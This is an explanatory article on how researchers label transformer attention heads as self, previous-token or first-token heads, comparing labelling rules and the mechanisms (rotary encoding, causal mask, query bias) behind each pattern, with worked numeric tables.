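# Labelling attention heads as self, previous-token or first-token, and testing the labels across query positions

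## Attention heads and the three patterns

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. At each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it has access to and adds the result to that token's vector. Researchers often label a head by where most of its weight goes, and three labels are especially common. A self head puts most of its weight on the current token, a previous-token head on the token just before it, and a first-token head on the first token of the text.

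Such a label conveniently replaces a large table of numbers with one or two words, but it can mislead if it is based on a small part of the table.

### Queries, keys and the attention pattern

A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It gets each one by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix that stays fixed after training. The query and the keys determine how much weight each token receives, and the head uses these weights to average the values.

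The arithmetic is short, and Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, set it out in full. For a token at position i (the query position) and a token at position j (the key position), the head computes a score:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here q(i) is the query, k(j) is the key and d is the number of entries in each vector. The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products, so the score is high when the query and key point in similar directions.

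Scores can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to 1:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 0)) + exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

The sum in the denominator stops at position i because of the causal mask. Models such as GPT-2 learn to predict the next token, and they could simply copy it if a head had access to later tokens during training. The mask prevents this by adding minus infinity to the score of every key position after the query. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight, and the weights on the remaining tokens still sum to 1.

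Suppose the token at position 2 has scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 3.0 for positions 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials are about 2.72, 1.65 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.11, 0.07 and 0.82. Position 2 scores two points higher than position 0 and gets about seven times the weight, which is why attention so often looks concentrated on one token. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by one last matrix, and adds the output to the vector at position 2.

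Each query position produces one such set of weights. Stacked in order, these sets form the head's attention pattern, a table with one row per query position and one column per key position. Each row sums to 1.

An attention pattern depends on both the head and the text. The head's matrices stay the same, but a new text brings new vectors and therefore a new pattern. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) therefore warned in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that patterns on a single passage cannot give much confidence about how a head behaves in general.

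The table also leaves out what information a head takes and how the head writes it. Elhage and colleagues showed that these are separable from which tokens the head takes information from, which is all that the labels self, previous-token and first-token describe. Two previous-token heads can therefore copy quite different things. Some heads that attend mainly to the current token may even delete information that earlier layers wrote, though Elhage and colleagues offered this only as a possibility.

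### Three patterns on six tokens

In this example, each word of "Rain fell on the old roof" is one token, and positions are numbered from 0 to 5. The weights below are invented and tidier than those of most real heads. A dash marks a position that the causal mask hides.

A self head:

| Query position | 0 Rain | 1 fell | 2 on | 3 the | 4 old | 5 roof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 Rain | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
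| 1 fell | 0.15 | 0.85 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 on | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| 3 the | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.82 | – | – |
| 4 old | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.82 | – |
| 5 roof | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

The large weights are on the main diagonal, where the key position equals the query position. The row for "on" is the worked example above.

A previous-token head:

| Query position | 0 Rain | 1 fell | 2 on | 3 the | 4 old | 5 roof |
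| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 Rain | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 fell | 0.88 | 0.12 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 on | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.08 | – | – | – |
| 3 the | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.07 | – | – |
| 4 old | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.07 | – |
| 5 roof | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

The large weights are now one step below the diagonal. At "roof", 0.80 of the attention goes to "old", and at "old", the same share goes to "the".

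A first-token head:

| Query position | 0 Rain | 1 fell | 2 on | 3 the | 4 old | 5 roof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 Rain | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 fell | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 on | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.09 | – | – | – |
| 3 the | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | – | – |
| 4 old | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | – |
| 5 roof | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

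Here the first column takes nearly everything, whatever the current word is.

The top row is the same in all three tables because "Rain" can only attend to itself. The row for "fell" doesn't distinguish the previous-token head from the first-token head, since "Rain" is both the previous token and the first one. Only the rows from "on" downward distinguish all three patterns.

Real heads often mix these patterns. In a two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the key head in the first layer attended mostly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the token two back. They also found a head in a one-layer model that attended to either the current or the previous token. It seems fair to call the first head a previous-token head, but any single label for the second would leave out half of its behaviour.

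### Head names, the BOS token and induction heads

Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number within that layer. Both counts usually start at 0, so L4H11 is the twelfth head of the fifth layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its 144 heads run from L0H0 to L11H11. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) write 9.6 for what others call L9H6.

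Many models place a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, at the start of a text, so some papers call a first-token head a BOS head. The two names are not quite equivalent, because a first-token head is defined by the position it attends to, whether or not a BOS token is there. Developers usually join their training documents into one long stream and cut it into equal pieces, and Gu and colleagues note that a piece can begin with any token. According to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), the developers of Meta's Llama-2 models added the BOS token before cutting the text, so a mostly random token ended up at position 0.

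Induction heads often come up alongside these three types. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. The head's target depends on what the text repeats, so it has no fixed place in the table.

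### Where the labels came from

The labels began as descriptions of attention plots. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained models to translate English into seven languages and plotted the attention weights of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence. They saw four recurring patterns: attention to the word itself, the previous word, the next word and the end of the sentence. Heads that attended to the word itself were most common in the first layer. Raganato and Tiedemann looked only at heads whose plots were easy to interpret, so they could not determine what share of heads had a clear pattern.

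*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) introduced a tool for displaying attention and shows all three patterns in the tables above. In GPT-2 small, the tool showed an early head focused on the same token, another on the previous token, and many heads that put all of their attention on the first token. Vig interpreted the first-token pattern as a "null" one, which a head produces when the linguistic property it responds to is absent from the text. The display covered only one short sentence, but the interpretation has held up well.

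Within months, two papers counted heads that fit such patterns. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) also studied translation models. They called a head "positional" if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, which in practice meant the token just before or just after. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a Google model with no causal mask, so its heads can attend forwards as well as backwards. They averaged the attention of its 144 heads over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five put more than half on the next one, while most heads gave the current token little. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues suspected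 that this attention let a head do nothing, much as Vig had proposed for the first token in GPT-2.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted whole attention patterns by shape. They labelled about 400 by hand and trained an image classifier on them to label the rest. Their five classes were vertical, diagonal, a mix of those two, block and heterogeneous. Vertical stripes came mainly from attention to BERT's special tokens. Their diagonal class covered attention to the previous or next token, so it does not match the self head's diagonal in the first table. The heterogeneous class, which had no distinct structure, made up between 32% and 61% of patterns, depending on the task.

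In 2021 and 2022, research on circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together, showed how models use previous-token heads. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads in their two-layer model relied on a previous-token head in the layer below. That head copies information about each token into the next position, and the induction head uses the copy to find tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Wang and colleagues then found previous-token heads in a larger, 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The first-token pattern got its modern name in 2023, when Xiao and colleagues used the term "attention sinks" for tokens that draw attention regardless of their meaning. In Llama-2-7B, they saw heavy attention to the first token throughout the model, except in the bottom two layers.

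Circuit research also changed which rows of the table people look at. The 2019 studies of BERT and translation models used many rows. Voita and colleagues counted over tokens, Clark and colleagues averaged, and Kovaleva and colleagues classified whole attention maps. But a circuit often depends on a few positions. Wang and colleagues describe some of their heads as active at the second mention of a name and others at the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. To explain that answer, it makes sense to look at the row for that last position.

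Recent papers measure these patterns in different ways. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) scores heads by their mean attention to the current or the preceding position. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, sorts heads into six classes, including self, previous-token and first-token, by their attention from the one query position that matters for the task. Xu's test texts are 256 tokens long, so the causal mask leaves 32,896 weights in each head's attention table. The last row holds 256 of them, less than 1%, and a label based on that row alone may not match the label another row would give.

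## From one row of attention to a label

Turning a row of attention weights into a label takes a rule. Researchers use several, and the rules can disagree about the same row. Take "Rain fell on the old roof" again, with a head less tidy than the three in the earlier tables. At "roof", its weights are:

| Key position | 0 Rain | 1 fell | 2 on | 3 the | 4 old | 5 roof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
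| Weight | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The first, previous and current tokens together receive 0.90 of the attention. One could argue for any of the three labels, or for leaving the head unlabelled.

### The largest weight

The simplest rule picks the token with the largest weight:

j* = the key position j ≤ i with the largest A(i, j)

The row is first-token if j* = 0, previous-token if j* = i − 1 and self if j* = i. Here "Rain" has the largest weight by only 0.04, so the row is first-token. Moving 0.03 of the weight from "Rain" to "roof" would make it a self row.

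A row goes without a label only if some other token, such as "fell", gets the most attention. The top token may get only slightly more than the rest. A head that spreads its attention almost evenly over 256 tokens gives each one about 0.004. If position 0 gets 0.005 and no other token gets as much, the head counts as a first-token head under this rule.

The attention sink is a bigger problem because the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Where that happens, the rule labels almost every head as first-token, including heads that also give a lot of attention to a more interesting token.

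### A fixed threshold

A threshold rule gives a row a label only if the target's weight is above some cut-off ε:

A(i, target) > ε

With ε = 0.4, the example row gets no label. With ε = 0.3, it is only first-token, because the weight on "roof" is exactly 0.3 and the rule requires more than ε. If the rule required at least ε, the row would also be self. With ε = 0.25, all three labels apply. Only a cut-off of 0.5 or more guarantees at most one label, because two weights in the same row can't both be above one half.

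Rows that fit no class are therefore a mixed group under this rule. At ε = 0.4, they include both rows with no pattern and the example row, which has 90% of its weight on three well-defined targets.

There is no standard cut-off. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses 0.3, adapting a metric from earlier work on attention sinks. Mamba models have no attention heads in the usual sense, so the paper computes an equivalent attention table for each channel and applies the cut-off to the average weight on the first token.

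Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, apply a threshold to every weight in the table. Weights above it become 1 and the rest become 0. They then calculate what fraction of the 1s have another 1 diagonally below and to the right:

diagonal score = (number of pairs with H(i, j) = 1 and H(i+1, j+1) = 1) / (number of 1s)

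Here H is the table of 0s and 1s. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found heads in which each token attends mainly to itself, which they call anchor heads. But the diagonal score doesn't depend on which diagonal the 1s are on, so a perfect previous-token head scores as high as a perfect self head. Nguyen and colleagues use one cut-off, a score above 0.3, to select both anchor heads and "copy heads", whose short diagonals link a phrase to an earlier copy of it. This works for them because they adjust both kinds of head, but labelling a head as self would also require checking that the 1s are on the main diagonal.

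Fixed cut-offs also assume that the weights on the tokens sum to 1. In some newer models they don't, because a learned sink parameter takes part in the softmax and absorbs some of the attention. A head that would give 0.5 to the first token in an ordinary model might then give it 0.2, with 0.3 going to the parameter. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the parameter doesn't always absorb all the spare attention. In DeepSeek-V4, for example, the first token can still get a substantial share. The paper recommends adding the first token's weight to the parameter's in such models.

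### Weighting by the value vectors

A token with a large weight still adds little to a head's output if its value vector is short. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, take this into account by multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector:

j* = the key position j ≤ i with the largest A(i, j) · ‖v(j)‖

The double bars stand for length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The label is "Diagonal" if j* = i, "Sink" if j* = 0 and "Other" otherwise. Mudarisov and colleagues leave out query position 0, where the current token is also the first one.

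Suppose the value vector of "Rain" is 0.15 times as long as the others, which all have length 1:

| Key position | 0 Rain | 1 fell | 2 on | 3 the | 4 old | 5 roof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Length of value vector | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.051 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

"Roof" now ranks first by a wide margin, so the row is labelled self. "Rain" has dropped from first place to just above "the". The label would have changed even if the value vector for "Rain" had been much longer, since "roof" ranks first whenever the "Rain" vector is less than 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88, times as long as the "roof" vector.

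Real ratios are far below that. Mudarisov and colleagues divided the length of the first token's value vector by the median length in the same head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in all five models. They describe the first token's value vector as three to ten times shorter than a typical one, though a ratio of 0.05 would make it twenty times shorter.

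*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the entries of the sink token's value vector vary much less than those of other tokens' value vectors, as would happen if the sink token's entries were all close to zero.

With a ratio of 0.30, a row is labelled first-token only if the first token has more than 3.3 times the weight of the next-highest candidate. At 0.15 it needs 6.7 times, and at 0.05 it needs 20 times. At "roof", the clear first-token head from the earlier table gave 0.78 to "Rain" and 0.07 to "roof" itself. With a ratio of 0.15, "Rain" scores 0.117 against 0.07 for "roof", so the row stays first-token. With a ratio of 0.05, "Rain" falls to 0.039 and the row is labelled self, although the head gives its own token only 7% of its attention.

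The other tokens' value vectors had fairly similar lengths within each head, so the multiplication seldom changes the order among them unless their weights are close. Its main effect is to lower the first token's rank. The rule is therefore a poor way to find attention sinks but a better way to find which token contributes most to a head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* suggests looking for sinks by combining a high attention weight with a short value vector. A first-token row that becomes a self row under value weighting may therefore still be a good example of a sink.

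Length isn't a complete measure of contribution, however, because the last matrix the head applies can stretch some directions more than others, and because direction itself matters. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token's value vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.) They think the first token may subtract a little of what the head usually adds, in which case attending to it would still have a small effect.

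Previous-token rows fall into the "Other" class. Mudarisov and colleagues label a whole head by voting over rows and texts, and if "Other" wins most often, they call it a Reset head, meaning one with no privileged source. A perfect previous-token head would be labelled Reset, even though it attends to the same relative position every time. Adding a class for j* = i − 1 would fix this without any other change to the method.

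### Selectivity

Xu uses a ratio instead of a raw weight. It compares the attention on a target with the attention on an ordinary position, and Xu calls it selectivity. The six classes have these targets for a query at position t:

- **Self:** position t.
- **Previous-token:** position t − 1.
- **First-token:** position 0.
- **Local:** positions t − 2 to t − 5, averaged.
- **Duplicate-token:** an earlier occurrence of the current token.
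- **Induction:** the token right after that earlier occurrence.

Each test text contains random filler, a pair of tokens A B, more filler and then A again. All six targets exist at the second A, so one row is enough to score every class. A head goes into the class with the highest selectivity if that selectivity is at least 30×. Otherwise it stays unclassified.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* prints the formula as:

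selectivity = (attention to the target positions) / [1/(T − k)]

T is the number of tokens in the text and k is the number of target positions. For a class with one target in a text of 256 tokens, the denominator is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

The paper's results can't come from this formula. A head can't give a target more than 100% of its attention, so the ratio can't go above 255. Yet Xu reports a previous-token selectivity of 27,776× for L6H9 in a 124-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 small. For one head in Pythia 1B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, the figure is about 98 million. L11H14 in the smaller Pythia 410M scores 287× for first-token, which also exceeds the limit, and 124× for induction. By the printed formula, it would be giving 113% of its attention to one token and 49% to another.

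The numbers are consistent if the denominator is the attention that the head actually gives to other positions, which seems to be how Xu calculated it. For a 51-million-parameter model, the paper lists a separate baseline for each head, with values of 0.003 and 0.004, and divides by it. Two companion papers, Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) and *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), describe the denominator in words as a "uniform-other baseline" and don't mention 1/(T − k).

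Xu needed 32-bit numbers for the earliest versions of Pythia 1B because the baselines were too small for 16-bit numbers, which go down to about 0.00000006. A constant baseline of 0.0039 would not cause that problem, but an average over the other positions shouldn't either, because an untrained head spreads its attention widely. The listed baselines are better evidence of how Xu calculated them.

If the baseline is the average over all other positions, and a is the attention on a single target, then the remaining attention is 1 − a and the formula becomes:

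selectivity = a / [(1 − a)/(T − 1)] = (T − 1) · a/(1 − a)

The 30× bar then corresponds to a slightly different share of attention. With the constant baseline, 255a = 30, so a = 30/255, or about 12%. With the measured one, 255a = 30(1 − a), so a = 30/285, or about 10.5%. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Selectivity at 256 tokens | Attention on target, constant baseline | Attention on target, measured baseline |
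| --- | --- | --- |
| 30× | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 50× | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| 100× | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| 287× | impossible | 53.0% |
| 27,776× | impossible | 99.1% |

The misprint, if it is one, therefore hardly affects which heads get a label, but it matters a great deal for interpreting large selectivity values. Once a target has nearly all the attention, selectivity mostly reflects how little is left over. The strongest previous-token head in Pythia 160M scores 81,792×, almost three times as much as L6H9, but it gives its target only slightly more attention (99.7% versus 99.1%).

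A 10.5% threshold is also low for a label that people tend to read as "this head attends to itself". A head could give 12% of its attention to the current token and 80% to a comma in the middle of the text, and still be labelled a self head at about 35×. The largest-weight rule would leave that row without a label. This case is plausible, since *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* points out that punctuation can act as a local sink.

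Apart from such cases, the two rules are similar. Selectivity increases with a, so among classes with a single target, the class with the highest selectivity is the one whose target has the largest weight. Xu's method is in effect a largest-weight rule that considers only certain targets and requires the chosen one to receive at least about a tenth of the attention.

The 30× threshold is well above chance, at least for induction. When Xu repeatedly scored heads on randomly chosen targets, the 99th percentile of those scores was below 2× in every model tested. Xu uses a stricter threshold of 50× to pick induction heads for removal, based on an experiment on Pythia 410M in which removing every head above 50× reduced accuracy on the induction test to zero. No such experiment supports the 30× threshold for the self or first-token classes, so it looks more like a convention.

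In the 124-million-parameter model, only two of the 30 heads that ranked highest for varied output during training fell below the threshold for a label. These two, L1H10 and L9H8, had best scores of 11× to 13×, or 4% to 5% of their attention. Xu describes them as diffuse heads with no dominant pattern.

The bar only makes sense for texts of a similar length. In the six-token example, the constant baseline caps selectivity at 5×, and "Rain" scores 2.6× with the measured baseline, so the row is unclassified either way. The test for sink tokens in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* has a similar limit. A token counts as a sink if the total attention it receives is a large multiple of the average across tokens, for example 1,000 times. Every row sums to 1, so the average total is 1 and the largest possible total equals the number of tokens. With that threshold, no token can pass in a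 text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

### Labelling by best class or screening every head

If the example row comes from a text of 256 tokens, the first token still gets 0.34, the previous token 0.26 and the current token 0.30, and the other 253 tokens share the remaining 0.10. With the measured baseline, the selectivities are about 131× for first-token, 90× for previous-token and 109× for self. All three are far above the threshold, but the head gets only the first-token label.

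Xu calls this best-class ranking and recommends it when the classes are fairly balanced, which they aren't in many models. In the three models of about a billion active parameters that Xu tested, this method labelled between 54% (Pythia 1B) and 78% (OLMo 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI) of heads as first-token heads. When the first token draws so much attention, it can outscore another target that also matters.

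The alternative is to screen all heads for one class. A head passes if its selectivity for that class is high enough, even if its best class is a different one. Xu considers this necessary when at least 70% of a model's heads are first-token heads, but also uses it on Pythia 1B, where the share is well below 70%.

Pythia 410M shows how much the choice can matter. When Xu gave a best class to the 80 heads that ranked highest for varied output, only one was labelled an induction head. Screening all 384 heads for an induction selectivity of at least 50× found 11. One of them was L11H14, the head with 287× for first-token and 124× for induction. Removing it alone halved performance on the induction test, so calling it a first-token head isn't useful for explaining how the model does induction. Part of the gap between one and 11 comes from the ranking, which can exclude heads before they get a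 label.

Screening can put a head in more than one class. In OLMo 1B and its sister model OLMoE, some heads were in both the induction set and the previous-token set. Adding up the sets would count these heads twice, so best-class labels are still better for working out the share of heads of each type.

Xu puts a head in the previous-token set only if its previous-token selectivity is at least 100× and previous-token is its best class. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the first token and 35% to the previous one has a previous-token selectivity of about 137×, but Xu leaves it out because its first-token score is higher. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* keeps the best-class requirement and describes the induction set in the same way, while *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* screens all heads for induction. In a model with many first-token heads, the best-class requirement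 could exclude many heads that also attend to the previous token.

The baseline also matters more for screening than for best-class labels. The term "uniform-other" doesn't specify whether the first token counts among the other positions when it isn't the target. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and the baseline includes that token, no other single target can reach 30×, because even the whole remaining 10% would score only about 28×. If the baseline excludes it, a target needs only 1.1% of the head's attention to pass. Anyone repeating the screen on a model with strong sinks would have to settle this first, ideally from Xu's published code.

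## What produces each pattern

A label that holds across query positions is a structural label, because it describes the head and not just one row. We can reasonably expect structural labels because a head uses the same matrices at every position, and each of the three patterns has a mechanism that can favour the same kind of target across rows.

The target of a self or previous-token head moves with the query, so the head's scores need to depend on the distance between two tokens. A first-token head's target is always position 0, which needs a high score from nearly every query.

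### Rotary encoding and offsets

Without a position signal, a head's scores would depend only on which tokens are in the text. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that under that condition a single head could not be a reliable self or previous-token head. Their counterexample is a BOS token followed by the same word twice. Both copies of the word have the same key, so the second copy gives itself and the first copy equal scores, and neither can get more than half of the attention. The proof covers only a head working alone, because a head in a later layer can pick up position information from earlier layers.

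Most recent open models supply position information through rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair rotates by g radians per token, it rotates by i·g in the query at position i and by j·g in the key at position j.

The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotation leaves the lengths alone. If the key's arrow starts at an angle θ from the query's, the angle after rotation is θ + j·g − i·g, so the pair contributes this much to the score (before the division by √d):

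‖q‖ · ‖k‖ · cos(θ + (j − i)·g)

The positions i and j now appear only as the offset j − i. The lengths and θ still come from the tokens' vectors, so the score also depends on content.

Barbero and colleagues use this to construct both kinds of head. For a self head, every query and key is the same arrow, so θ = 0 and the cosine peaks at j = i. For a previous-token head, every key starts one step ahead of the query, so θ = g. The cosine becomes cos((j − i + 1)·g), which peaks at j = i − 1. With one pair, g = 1 and a maximum score of 5, the scores are:

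| Tokens back from the query | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self head | 5.0 | 2.7 | −2.1 | −4.9 | −3.3 | 1.4 |
| Previous-token head | 2.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 | −2.1 | −4.9 | −3.3 |

These scores apply at every query position. In "Rain fell on the old roof", the self head gives the current token 91% of its attention at "the" and 89% at "roof", where the head can attend to two more tokens.

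One pair is not enough for a longer text. An arrow that turns 1 radian per token has almost come full circle after six tokens, so the self head's score is back up to 4.8 at that distance. Real heads combine many pairs that turn at different rates, from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian, so only the intended offset lines them all up. Longer query and key vectors widen the gaps between scores, and for a text of any fixed length they can bring the target's weight as close to 1 as desired.

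Google's Gemma 7B seems to have learned something very similar. Barbero and colleagues found a self head and a previous-token head in its first layer, and both rely mainly on the fastest-turning pairs. For seven tokens of one text, they report that the previous-token head scored the previous token between 13.7 and 35.3 and the current token between −1.5 and 5.2. The smallest gap was 10.6 points, which gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one. Content clearly affected the height of the peak, but not by nearly enough to move it.

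The purpose of a self head is less clear. Each token's vector already passes from layer to layer without attention, and Barbero and colleagues wonder whether the pattern is a training "bug".

### Learned positions in GPT-2

Instead of using rotation, GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. This arithmetic doesn't force the resulting scores to depend only on the offset, so the model has to learn that regularity. The learned vectors form a helix, according to the post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, so a step from one position to the next is much the same movement anywhere in the text. This may help the model learn the regularity.

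Another post, *positional kernels of attention heads*, separates position from content by writing each key as the sum of a position part P(j) and a content part E(j). The exponential of the score then splits into two factors:

exp(s(i, j)) = exp(q(i) · P(j) / √d) × exp(q(i) · E(j) / √d)

If the position factor favours the previous token over another token by 20 to 1, the other token gets more attention only if its content factor is more than 20 times as large. In the first layer, the position factors alone give the pattern that a head would produce if every token were the same word. For L0H7 in GPT-2 small, this pattern is concentrated on nearby tokens and has nearly the same shape at different query positions. The split between position and content is only approximate in later layers, where the model has built up other kinds of position information.

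An experiment on GPT-2 small suggests that previous-token heads don't rely on the position vector just before their own to find their target. Averaging the position vectors in groups of 10 gives ten neighbouring tokens the same vector, which should make it impossible to tell which of them came last. But the main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, kept their patterns, and the model could still repeat two words in the right order with more than 99% confidence. Performance only started to break down with groups of about 50 to 100.

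The missing information comes from the causal mask. Some early heads spread their attention over all the tokens so far, and their output changes steadily as the text gets longer. This gives each token a second position signal. A follow-up test blocked every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern even though the original position vectors were intact.

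L2H2 and L3H3 use the second signal indirectly. Their scores rise towards the end of the text, and the mask removes everything after the current token. They also give a lower score to any token that matches the current one, so the previous token scores highest. L4H11's scores, by contrast, have an actual peak one step back, and it appears to combine the output of the earlier, messier previous-token heads. Averaging the second signal in groups of 10 badly damaged L2H2 but had little effect on L4H11.

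This method works less well when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then matches the current one and gets the lower score too. L4H11 also performs worse on such repeats, presumably because it depends on the earlier heads.

### How position 0 becomes a sink

A fixed offset can't explain a first-token head, because the first token is at a different distance from every query. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether rotation matters by giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. They removed the BOS token and measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. The share stayed at about 93% in Llama-2-7B and didn't drop much in any of the other four models.

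The causal mask matters much more. In Llama models, it starts a chain of three steps.

First, the token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is built from a single value vector. Every later token gets an average of several value vectors, which partly cancel out. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate the effect for value vectors of length 1 that all have a cosine of α with some shared direction:

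expected squared length of the average = α² + (1 − α²) × (sum of the squared attention weights)

At position 0, the only weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. With α = 0.5 and ten equal weights, the squared length is 0.325, so the length is about 0.57. Peng and colleagues measured a similar decline in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the average length of the attention output fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64.

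Second, the unmixed vector causes a very large activation. Each layer of a transformer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token's vector separately. In an early layer, this network makes a few entries of the first token's vector very large. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced this in Llama-3.2-1B to a single entry of the network's input. In a text of five random tokens, that entry was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. The network's output for the first token reached about 400. Random input vectors had the same effect when their largest value was in that entry, but not when it was in either of the two other entries that Mao and colleagues tested.

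Third, the large entries give the first token a nearly constant key. Each layer rescales a token's vector before computing its key, which removes the vector's length but keeps its direction, and a few huge entries dominate the first token's direction. Peng and colleagues found that after two layers, the first token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B pointed almost the same way in every text, even without a BOS token. Its key therefore hardly changes between texts, and a head can learn queries that match it from any position.

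Experiments that recreate the first step at other positions support this account. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stopped the token at position 10 in Llama-2-7B from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink. They also created a sink by moving a token's attention output further from the average, but making the output longer didn't work. The lengths that Peng and colleagues measured are therefore probably a sign that the first token's vector is unmixed, not what triggers the sink.

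Kiya and colleagues forced the 16th token (position 15, counting from 0) to attend only to itself in five models. The share of heads that gave it more than 0.3 of their attention rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, 51% in Qwen2-7B and 47% in Pythia 1B. In Mistral-7B, it rose only from 4% to 15%. Intervening in just the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect, which is consistent with the sink forming early.

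### The query bias in GPT-2

GPT-2 arrives at the same pattern by another route. Its heads add a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query. If u(i) is the part of the query that depends on the token and b is the bias, the score (again before the division by √d) is:

(u(i) + b) · k(j) = u(i) · k(j) + b · k(j)

The last term doesn't contain i, so it raises or lowers every score in a column by the same amount wherever the query is, which is a very direct reason for a structural label.

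Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that this term is unusually large for position 0. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the position vector for position 0 into a signal with three very large entries. The key computed from this signal points roughly along the query bias, while the keys computed from other positions' signals tend to point away from it.

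To test each part, they changed the model and measured the average attention to the first token across 300 texts of 40 tokens each. They used only queries from the second half of each text and left out the first three layers and the last one.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Average attention to the first token |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
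| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Set the three matching columns of the key matrix to zero | 0.367 |
| Set three random columns of the key matrix to zero | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero, keeping its position vector | 0.561 |

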